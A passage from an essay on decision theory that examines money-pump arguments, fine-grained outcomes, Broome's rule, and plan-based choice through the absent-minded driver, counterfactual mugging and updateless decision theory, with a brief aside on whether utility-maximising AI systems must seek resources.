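John Broome raises the same problem for transitivity with a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. His preferences form a cycle. The cycle disappears if we treat staying at home when the alternative was Rome and staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering as different outcomes. He then ranks the first kind of staying at home above Rome,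 Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second kind. If we may always divide outcomes in this way, we can remove anyone's cycle.

When outcomes are coarse, such as who gets the treat or how much money someone has, the axioms rule out specific patterns of choice, some of which seem reasonable. Treating complete histories as outcomes allows those patterns, but it also allows almost any other.

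The word "almost" is needed because the construction with 1s and 0s works one tree at a time. No single utility function over histories can make Ines strictly prefer a different option in each of her two trees, unless her histories also record what the high tickets would have paid. "Outcomes are histories" therefore implies that any behaviour is consistent only if histories include the terms of the whole tree, or enough about them to tell one tree from another.

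The weaker result still affects a debate in AI safety. Some people have argued that a useful AI system won't be exploitable, that it will therefore maximise a utility function, and that a utility maximiser will seek ever more resources and recognise no rules about how it gets them. Rohin Shah's counterexample is a robot that always twitches. It maximises a utility function that assigns value only to histories in which it twitches at every step, and it doesn't seek resources. The robot is useless, but it shows that the danger must come from the particular utility function a system has, because merely having one implies so little.

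A later argument extends this to systems that could do useful work. A trading program could copy an expert profit-maximiser whenever the expert's next move would be legal, and otherwise make no trade. A utility function over histories of states and actions can reward exactly this behaviour, so an agent can have side constraints and still maximise expected utility. This is only a claim that such systems are possible. Whether developers will build them depends on how hard they are to train and how well they compete with less restricted ones.

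### Can the same outcome occur twice?

Fine-grained outcomes also cause trouble for the arguments for the axioms. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022), asks whether such arguments can support expected utility as a general rule, whatever the agent cares about. These arguments use decision trees in which the same outcome occurs at several points. But an outcome has to specify everything the agent cares about, which may include the choices it has made. In that case, the same outcome can't occur at two points that the agent reaches by different choices.

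Hammond's proof of transitivity compares a tree where the agent can take A at the first node with one where it can get A only after passing up B. If the agent treats these as two different outcomes, its choice in one tree puts no limit on its choice in the other. The proof of independence has the same weakness, because it compares a direct choice between A and B with a choice between them after a chance event. For the parent, we can't even draw the tree with the direct choice, because she can't choose "the younger child wins a fair toss" without a toss. So Hammond's premise that any outcome can appear at any end of any tree fails for her.

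Gustafsson describes the victim of the standard money pump as "back to the alternative you started with" but with less money. If the victim cares about having made the trades, the final alternative isn't quite the same as the first.

The Upfront Money Pump at first seems to do better, since its four ends are all different. Alex's preferences among these four complete histories could still form a cycle, and he would still pay. But when his preferences form a cycle, he prefers another end whichever one he reaches. Paying looked especially foolish because he bought something he could have had for free. We can say this only if having C after paying and having C after three refusals are the same for him apart from the dollar.

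A related problem affects von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives utilities from preferences over arbitrary lotteries when those preferences satisfy the axioms. Schwarz credits the point to James Dreier, who explained in 1996 how lotteries can become ill-defined when outcomes include everything an agent cares about. For the parent, the lotteries would include a coin toss that yields "a child gets the treat without any coin toss" on heads. She can hardly have a preference about a lottery that can't exist. Strictly speaking, she then violates completeness, but no dealer can exploit this, because none can offer her that lottery. We also can't measure in the usual way how much more she values a fair toss than a decision of her own. The argument in the table still holds, because it used only the order of her utilities.

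Savage's theory has the same problem with acts. His theorem assumes that for every outcome, there is an act that yields it in every state of the world. In Faria's example, the outcome includes anxiety about ending up with nothing, so an act that yields it for certain would have to make the agent anxious about a risk she isn't running. Savage also needs a stronger assumption, that an agent can rank every way of assigning outcomes to states. An act that gave someone a fair chance could then result in the outcome "being treated unfairly".

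The stronger assumption also brings back Allais's problem. Suppose we excuse Ines's preferences by adding a benefit of certainty to each $1 million in lottery 1. If she has to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, she must also rank an act that gives her $1 million without that benefit on every ticket. Her preferences may then show the original pattern again.

Faria reports Broome's reply that Savage's proof needs the assumption about acts, but the expected utility formula could still describe rational preferences if the assumption were false. Broome suspects that someone could derive the formula without it, but Faria objects that Broome gives no proof. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown how to manage with just two constant acts, but only for finite problems, and many of Savage's important results need infinitely many states.

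### Does anyone rank complete histories?

Critics have a more basic doubt about outcomes this large, which is that nobody ever chooses between two complete descriptions of the rest of their life. Someone who had to would probably rely on their preferences about the events in each life, which are the preferences people use every day. The critics also find it odd that, if decision theory is about complete histories, one of its most famous arguments treats preferences as being about what someone owns at a given moment.

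If A, B and C each included everything Alex cared about, one trip around the cycle would return him to the same outcome, and he would have lost nothing. To describe his loss, we have to include his money in the outcomes. But then he doesn't return to the same outcome, because he starts at C with $100 and ends at C with $97.

We don't need to tell every history apart. If you receive $100, you have no strong feelings about where one particular atom was five billion years ago. This indifference is as easy to recognise as your preference for $100 over $10. We can therefore group histories whose differences don't matter to the agent, and treat each group as one outcome.

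Money pumps can work with outcomes like these. Suppose Nora likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. She isn't being exploited, since she gets the history she wants. But suppose her preferences about next Monday alone also form a cycle, so that she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. If she holds a ticket for a red shirt that day, someone can swap it for a yellow one, then a green one, and then charge her a dollar for the red ticket she started with.

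This works because Nora doesn't care about the swaps themselves. If she enjoyed swapping tickets enough to pay a dollar for it, she would have no reason to complain. So a money pump can exploit people who value whole histories, as long as its trades don't affect how much they value each history. We can reasonably assume this for most people and most trades, though Schwarz is right that we can't assume it for every possible agent.

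### Broome's rule

If the emptiness comes from letting any difference between outcomes count, the obvious remedy is to restrict which differences count. Faria compares several proposals. Allais allowed only differences in money prizes, which makes his own pattern a clear violation of independence, but then the parent violates it too. Machina proposed in 1981 that outcomes may differ in any way we can physically observe. Amartya Sen would allow any difference in the world outside the mind.

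Broome proposes that two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The parent passes this test if it is rational to care about fairness. Alex can't pass it just by insisting that C before his trades is different from C after them. He has to name something about the trades that is worth caring about. The utility function that gives 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else also fails, since the mere fact that someone chooses an option is no reason to prefer it. Maurice's case depends on whether it really would be cowardly to stay at home, or at least on whether it's rational for him to mind, and Broome doesn't commit to an answer.

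The rule restores content to the axioms, but only if we first judge what is worth caring about. Moderate followers of David Hume will find this hard to accept. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome, 2009) distinguishes them from extreme Humeans, who think that no preference or set of preferences is irrational. Moderate Humeans agree about single preferences but think that some patterns, such as cycles, are irrational. Under Broome's rule, we can't find a cycle in Maurice's preferences until we have decided that he ought to be indifferent between two ways of staying at home. But then it would be irrational for him to prefer one way over the other, and moderate Humeans deny that any single preference is irrational.

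Gustafsson relies on a judgment of this kind when he calls it irrational for Ines to include her loyalty to the plan in the outcome. The money pump doesn't show that he is right, because the argument already assumes that judgment.

It is also hard to say whether some of the things people care about belong in outcomes. Allais himself objected that states of the world can affect one another's value. Lottery 1 attracts Ines because it pays $1 million on every ticket, which is not a property of any single ticket. Broome answers that the effects show up in each state separately, for example as anxiety or disappointment that she would feel there. He recognises that this doesn't cover Diamond's case, in which a decision can be unfair whatever anyone feels about it. At first he thought that unfairness could still be a property of an outcome, even though it depends on what would have happened in another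 state, just as a ship that rots at the bottom of the sea without ever catching fire was still inflammable. Faria notes that by 2006 Broome no longer thought the fairness in Diamond's case belonged in the outcomes.

Faria prefers to keep outcomes coarse and represent such concerns in a separate part of the theory. Suppose two options offer the same prizes with the same chances, but you learn the result of one a year later than the other. You might choose the later one because it lets you keep hoping. David Kreps and Evan Porteus published a model in 1978 that represents this kind of preference directly, in terms of when the agent learns the result. Faria shows that the model satisfies dynamic consistency and gives up plan reduction. Such an agent cares about different things than Fay does, but both deny that a lottery's final probabilities determine its value.

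This approach has a practical advantage. If a theory uses a number to represent how much Ines values certainty, the same number applies to her next decision, and her later choices can show that it was wrong. If we put certainty into the outcomes, we need a new description for each decision, and the theory doesn't specify how to write it. Faria accepts that this doesn't refute the fine-grained approach and concludes that different problems may call for different models.

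### An agent who wants only money

Schwarz suggests a way to save the argument without restricting what people may care about. In discussions of Newcomb's problem, philosophers stipulate that the person choosing wants only to get as much money as possible. If a decision rule gives this person bad advice, philosophers reject the rule for everyone, because they assume that the same rule connects everyone's beliefs and desires to their choices. We could test the alternatives to expected utility in the same way.

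1. Take an agent who is indifferent between any two worlds in which she has the same wealth, and who prefers any world in which she has more. Lotteries over money are well-defined for her, and the same amount can appear at many places in a tree.
2. If her preferences over these lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some function U of money represents them, and she ranks lotteries by their expected U.
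3. If U correctly measures her desires, it follows that whenever she fails to maximise expected utility, she violates an axiom.
4. If she violates an axiom, a sequence of choices can lead her to an avoidable loss of money. That is a bad result for someone who wants only money, so she should maximise expected utility.
5. The correct general rule must therefore agree with expected utility about monetary lotteries for agents like her. Expected utility is plausibly the simplest general rule that does.

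The stipulation doesn't include the agent's utilities. Schwarz's reason is that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth satisfies all the axioms. So even if we stipulated that each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent, we couldn't show that she violates an axiom whenever she doesn't maximise expected money.

Schwarz acknowledges that the third step is uncertain. U comes from the agent's choices among lotteries, so it might reflect how she feels about risk as well as how much she wants each sum. He thinks the step is arguably right for an agent this simple, but he doesn't think the method measures desires in general.

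The repair doesn't settle the disputes on which the fourth step depends. Machina's Ines and McClennen's can both want only money, and both keep it by following their plans. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) asks whether an agent's attitudes to risky prospects are among its ends or only a means of serving them, and argues that the dynamic argument for separability fails either way. If such attitudes are ends in themselves, we can't show that acting on them is irrational. Schwarz excludes that case by stipulating that his agent's only end is money. But to show that she must maximise expected utility, he would still need to rule out an agent who wants only money and avoids losses by sticking to the best plan.

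The fifth step is an inference to the best explanation, and Schwarz doesn't claim it is a proof. For someone who wants only money, many rules recommend the same choices as expected utility. One of these rules could also give extra weight to dividing chances evenly between the parent's children. The test couldn't detect that difference, because the agent in the test isn't choosing between people who could be treated fairly or unfairly.

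## Objections to treating all choices as one decision

An agent that chooses the best plan at the start and then sticks to it seems to make only one choice, because everything afterward just carries out the plan. If every series of choices reduces to a single choice of plan, then sequential choice poses no problems of its own, and an agent needs only a ranking of plans. This view is older than the first money pump, and one of the people who shaped decision theory around it thought it absurd if taken literally.

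### From many moves to one strategy

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the idea in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) to simplify games. A chess player normally decides on each move when it comes, but she could write down beforehand what she would do in every position she might face. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that she gives up no freedom by doing this, since each entry on her list can depend on everything she would know by then. They called such a list a strategy, which we have been calling a plan.

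For a single agent, the result is a table with a row for each plan and a column for each way chance might turn out. Ann's two dinners, with a 25% chance that the kitchen has only fish on the second evening, become:

| Plan | Both dishes available | Only fish available |
|---|---|---|
| Fish, then meat if available | 10 | 6 |
| Meat, then fish | 8 | 8 |
| Fish, then fish | 6 | 6 |
| Meat, then meat if available | 5 | 8 |

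Treating all of a person's choices as one decision removes their order and makes each complete plan an act in Savage's sense. Savage summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the rival approach with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". His son quotes both in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), along with Savage's admission that we can't even plan a picnic or play chess by the first proverb. Taken to its limit, that proverb would require each of us to choose one policy today for the rest of our life, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". Binmore points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that modern Bayesians nevertheless treat Savage's theory as the rational way to make every choice.

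Savage restricted the theory to what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the term with two proverbs: in a small world you can always look before you leap, and in a large one there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them. We make a small world by leaving things out. "Owning a car" might be an outcome in a small world, but in the grand world, which leaves nothing out, buying the car is only an act whose results depend on much else.

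Leaving details out of a decision problem can distort the answer. Suppose Ann thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow, and we ask whether she would rather win a ticket to an open-air concert if it rains or if it stays dry. The ticket is worth 3 to her in dry weather and 1 in the rain, so the bet on dry weather is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the bet on rain is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If our small world treats "ticket" as a single outcome with a single utility, we'll conclude that she thinks dry weather is three times as likely as rain. Savage knew that a small world could satisfy his axioms and still give the wrong probabilities. He had no rule for picking a good one, and thought it took judgment and experience.

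Others have kept the unrestricted ideal. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a 2012 LessWrong post in which Benja Fallenstein imagines a genie that makes decisions for you. The genie considers every possible lookup table, each specifying what to do in every conceivable situation, and picks the one that best satisfies your preferences. Unlike us, the genie doesn't need small worlds.

### Acts that aren't available yet

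A plan includes acts that the agent can't perform now. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that an agent at the first node of a decision tree can choose only among the options at that node. Unless the agent can bind itself to the plan, it can only predict what it will do later.

In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate case, a professor is invited to review a book and is the best person for the job. He is able to accept and then write the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. Suppose his review is worth 10, a review by someone else 6, and no review 0. "Accept and write" scores highest in a table of plans, but Jackson and Pargetter think he should decline. Their opponents reply that he should accept and write the review because nothing stops him from doing so, and that his laziness is no excuse.

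We can apply the recursion to his case if we treat his later choice as a chance event. If he thinks he would write the review with probability q, accepting is worth 10q, so he should accept only if q exceeds 0.6. He still needs a utility for each complete history, but he no longer picks the history he wants from a list.

Teddy Seidenfeld has argued that a tree and its table of plans can be different decision problems. For example, Ines, who has Allais's preferences, picks "gamble" when given the table for the tree in which high tickets pay nothing. In the tree, she can't pick that row. She can only enter the draw and then choose if she draws a low ticket, and unless she is resolute or counts past risks, she takes the $1 million. A defender of resolute choice would say that resolving to gamble makes the row available, but we have seen why Gustafsson disagrees.

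The best reply to the availability objection is that some agents don't need control over their later acts. Ann can't order tomorrow's dinner tonight, but she knows that tomorrow she will have the same utilities and will want the dinner her best plan includes. For her, predicting and planning give the same answer, as the equivalence proof showed. But this reply works only for agents that already maximise expected utility with a fixed utility function. Ines and the professor may not have all the options listed in the table, so we can't use the single-decision view as a premise to show that they ought to be like Ann.

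### More plans than atoms

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions ten times, and after each choice sees one of two things. By its first choice it has seen nothing, by its second it has made one of two observations, by its third one of four series of observations, and so on. A plan therefore has to cover

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

decision points. (It doesn't have to cover situations the agent could reach only by departing from it, so the agent's own past actions don't add to the count.) With two actions to choose from at each point, there are 2¹⁰²³ plans, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. Estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe are around 10⁸⁰.

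But backward induction can find a plan as good as any of these 2¹⁰²³ plans with only one comparison at each choice node. Even if the agent's utilities depend on every action as well as every observation, the tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 choice nodes, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. So although there are too many plans to compare one by one, that is no reason to doubt that the best plan is the right standard.

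The tree also grows quickly, reaching about 10¹⁸ complete histories after thirty rounds. An agent that has to remember only a count, like Ann when she cares only about how many of her dinners are fish, needs 55 records for ten rounds and 465 for thirty. For an agent whose preferences don't simplify like this, the recursion soon becomes as impractical as the list of plans.

A defender of the ideal can reply that a chess move can be a blunder even if no one can compute perfect play. I think that's correct, but an agent with limited time also has to decide how far ahead to look and when to stop thinking. The table of plans doesn't help with those decisions, because filling in the table is the work the agent is trying to limit.

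### Options nobody has thought of

More computing power won't help an agent that doesn't know which actions and outcomes to include in its decision tree. An answer to the LessWrong post on memoryless agents raises this problem, calling the extension of von Neumann–Morgenstern theory to real sequences of choices "a spherical cow too far", after the joke about physicists who simplify a cow to a sphere. The outcomes would have to be everything that could happen in the agent's future, and nobody knows what their actions will lead to or which actions will be open to them decades from now. Someone who chose a career in 1985, for example, couldn't have planned for the offer of a job designing websites.

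A common reply is that we don't have to describe the future in detail, because we can group histories whose differences don't matter to us. According to a comment in *a confusion about preference orderings*, we can therefore pretend that a bet has just two outcomes, "you get $10" and "you lose $5". This is Savage's small world again. We can check whether a detail matters if we left it out deliberately, as we could with the weather in Ann's case, but not if we haven't thought of it.

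An agent can also add a branch to its tree for "something unexpected". Say Nora is buying a plane ticket, which costs $200, or $210 if it's fully refundable. She can't list the things that might keep her at home, but in her experience something does about one time in ten. The refundable ticket costs her 0.9 × $210 = $189 on average, so she should buy it. Without the extra branch, she would see no reason to pay for the refund.

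This works because Nora knows roughly how often surprises happen and how much she would lose from them. But that knowledge doesn't tell her what to do when one occurs. She will then need a new decision tree, perhaps with outcomes she has never considered, and her old plan contains no instruction except to think again. So even an agent with unlimited computing power would have to leave some decisions until a surprise occurred.

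Money-pump arguments assume that the agent knows the whole decision problem in advance, so at most, the threat of exploitation gives the agent a reason to have utilities for the histories it can foresee.

### The absent-minded driver

None of this affects an ideal agent with a complete tree, unlimited computing power and a fixed utility function. But the proof that choosing a plan and deciding step by step lead to the same actions also requires that the agent have perfect recall and that chance not respond to the plan. Without these conditions, even an agent that maximises expected utility can get different answers from the two methods.

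Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he'll spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

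He can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second. If his plan is to leave at an exit he gets 0, and if it is to keep going he gets 1. But he can also let chance decide at each exit. If he continues with probability p, the plan is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit and reconsiders. With this plan, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so 3/5 of all the exits he reaches are first exits. He therefore gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first one. If he is at the second, continuing with probability p is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. His expected utility now seems to be

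3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This comes to 1.6 for p = 2/3 and reaches its maximum of 1.8 at p = 1/3. So he wants to change his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. If he made this change at every exit, his plan would be worth only 1.

The new plan doesn't satisfy him either. If he continues with probability 1/3, then 3/4 of the exits he reaches are first exits, and by the same calculation he would now rather continue with probability 1/2.

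| Probability of continuing | Value at the bar | What he would prefer at an exit |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 | 1.19 | 4/9 |

The only plan the driver has no wish to change is p = 4/9, which is worse than the plan he made at the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein contrast this with problems that have perfect recall, where a plan is optimal if and only if the agent never wants to revise it. The equivalence proof let the agent pick the best continuation after each event separately, but the driver can't do this because he has to use the same p at both exits.

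A commenter on Wei Dai's LessWrong post about the puzzle, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, points out that the driver's reasoning at the exit goes wrong by counting some trips twice. It counts a trip past both exits once for each exit, though the driver gets only one payoff from that trip.

Counting exits is correct if there is something to win or lose at each of them. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, has a case like this. A traveller has a 1/2 chance of leaving the road at each of two intersections, and can't tell them apart. At each one, she can buy a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if she gets past both. Before the trip, a ticket is worth only $25, so she would refuse it. But if she buys one at every intersection, she expects to gain

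1/2 × (−30) + 1/4 × (−60) + 1/4 × (200 − 60) = $5,

because a ticket at the second intersection is worth $50. Two thirds of the intersections she reaches are first ones, and with that probability a ticket is worth about $33 on average, so her beliefs at the intersection lead her to the right decision.

Aumann and his colleagues think that there is no paradox in the driver's case either. The version of their argument in Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Absent-Minded Driver* starts from the availability objection. At an exit, the driver controls only what he does there, so he should take his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 there. Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth

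3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

Since the two are equally good, he has no reason to abandon the plan he made at the bar.

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa argues that we should describe decision problems so that no path passes twice through situations the agent can't tell apart. The driver then becomes two agents, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein reply that we need not see him this way. The driver knows he'll be in exactly the same position at the other exit, they argue, so he can reasonably treat a change of mind now as evidence of what he will do there.

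The solution also has a practical weakness. Wei Dai notes that a choice can pass this test at the exits without belonging to the best plan, and that if the driver can't randomise, no choice passes it. If he plans to keep going, he is equally likely to be at either exit, and leaving is worth 2 while continuing is worth 1. Yet if he can't randomise, "keep going" is the best plan he can make at the bar. So the driver can use the step-by-step method to confirm the best plan in the original problem, but he can't rely on it to find one. Piccione and Rubinstein say he should obviously commit to the best plan, though they have no firm view on what resolves the conflict.

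### Counterfactual mugging

In the other puzzle, the agent remembers everything. Vladimir Nesov presented it on LessWrong in 2009 as "counterfactual mugging". A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, the predictor has explained all this to you, and you must decide whether to pay.

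Assume that you care only about money and value each dollar equally. As a plan, paying is worth

1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $4,950,

and refusing is worth nothing. But if you work backward from the last choice, you start at the node after tails, where paying costs $100 and gets you nothing. So you refuse, and because the predictor can foresee that, you would have got nothing on heads either.

The two methods give different answers because your plan affects outcomes that are modeled as chance. Whether you receive the $10,000 on heads depends on what you would do on tails, a branch you never reach if the coin lands heads. In the equivalence proof, by contrast, the agent could improve one branch without affecting any other.

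The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability r, whether you would pay or refuse, then paying is worth 5,000r − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r). Paying is the better plan whenever r is greater than 0.505.

You could object that the predictor rewards you for being the kind of person who pays, not for the act of paying. Before the toss, you had a good reason to become that kind of person, and to bind yourself to paying if you could. After tails, there is no reward left to earn. On this view, your earlier reason to bind yourself doesn't show that you should pay if you are still free to refuse.

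The objection is harder to maintain against a variant that LessWrong users call the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Here the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Paying after heads can't affect whether you get the $10,000, because that depends on what you would have done after tails, and vice versa. An agent that decides step by step therefore refuses either way and gets nothing, while one that would pay either way ends up with $9,900 however the coin lands. The agent that refuses has a fixed utility function over complete histories, perfect recall and well-behaved beliefs, but it is still certain to do worse than it could have. Our earlier proof that such an agent is safe doesn't apply, because it also assumed that chance events don't depend on the agent's plan.

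### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced on LessWrong, recommends following the plan in both puzzles. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation. An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility by the beliefs it had before observing anything. It then does what that policy prescribes for its actual observation, even if another act would be better given that observation. So it pays after tails, and it leaves the highway with probability 1/3 at each exit.

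In the driver's case, the agent never uses the probability that it is at the first exit. Wei Dai suspects that professional theorists looked for a more complicated answer partly because, intuitively, that probability should matter. He also suggests that the policy may seem too alien for people to follow, whereas an AI could modify itself to use any decision theory.

An updateless agent resembles a resolute one, but it will also act on a policy it never adopted. If you hear about the predictor only after the coin has landed, you can't have resolved beforehand to pay, but an updateless agent pays anyway. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes the theory as a way of making commitments retroactively, as if from the time the agent came into existence. An agent with unlimited computing power could have made all its commitments then, but a real agent can't think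 through every possible one at birth, so it makes each when it realises that it would have been valuable. The large number of possible plans, which seemed to count against treating all choices as one decision, is therefore the reason to have such a theory.

An agent that treats all its choices as one decision depends heavily on its original beliefs. Suppose it initially thought it just as likely to meet a different predictor, one who gives $10,000 on heads to people who would refuse to pay on tails. If it can't tell the two predictors apart when asked to pay, the possible rewards cancel out and it should keep its $100. An ordinary agent could learn from experience which predictor it was dealing with and ignore the other. An updateless agent can also respond to that evidence, since its policy covers every observation, but it still gives weight to possibilities that the evidence has ruled out.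 If its original beliefs were badly wrong, they may distort its choices permanently.

The researcher Scott Garrabrant thinks that updatelessness undermines utility theory. In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, he claims that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds where the observation went differently. In the derivation of independence, separability is that assumption. The essay goes further, suggesting that the agents most stable under reflection may be the ones that violate independence.

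Paying in counterfactual mugging is consistent with independence. Let N be keeping your $100, P paying it, and M receiving $10,000. You prefer N to P, and yet you choose a coin flip between P and M. You would violate independence if you preferred that flip to one between N and M, but nobody offers you the second flip. If your policy is to keep your money on tails, you get nothing on heads, so the two policies differ in both branches and independence doesn't apply. In its usual form, updateless decision theory maximises expected utility over policies, so its agents obey independence in ranking the lotteries that policies produce, even when they act against separability.

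This reply doesn't refute Garrabrant, who says only that rational agents needn't have a utility function. We could give an updateless agent any complete ranking of lotteries and let it pick the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. With Ines's ranking, it would violate independence and still carry out its policy, as the resolute Ines does.

Fallenstein tried to rule this out for her genie. She thinks that if one result of an experiment would make a course of action more attractive to you than it is now, and the other result would make it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive. The essay concedes too much when it grants that independence is almost trivial for a genie that chooses once among complete plans, and objects only that real agents live in time. Fallenstein's principle concerns how you would evaluate a plan after the experiment, but the genie doesn't need to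 reevaluate its plan. It could rank lookup tables by their worst possible result, which violates independence, and no later choice would conflict with its ranking. One participant in the discussion of Garrabrant's comment observed that an agent that makes a single decision has no other decisions for it to cohere with. Someone who treats all choices as one therefore can't defend independence by arguing that violating it leads to a bad sequence of choices. They have to defend it directly as a principle about lotteries, which Allais's defenders disputed in the first place.
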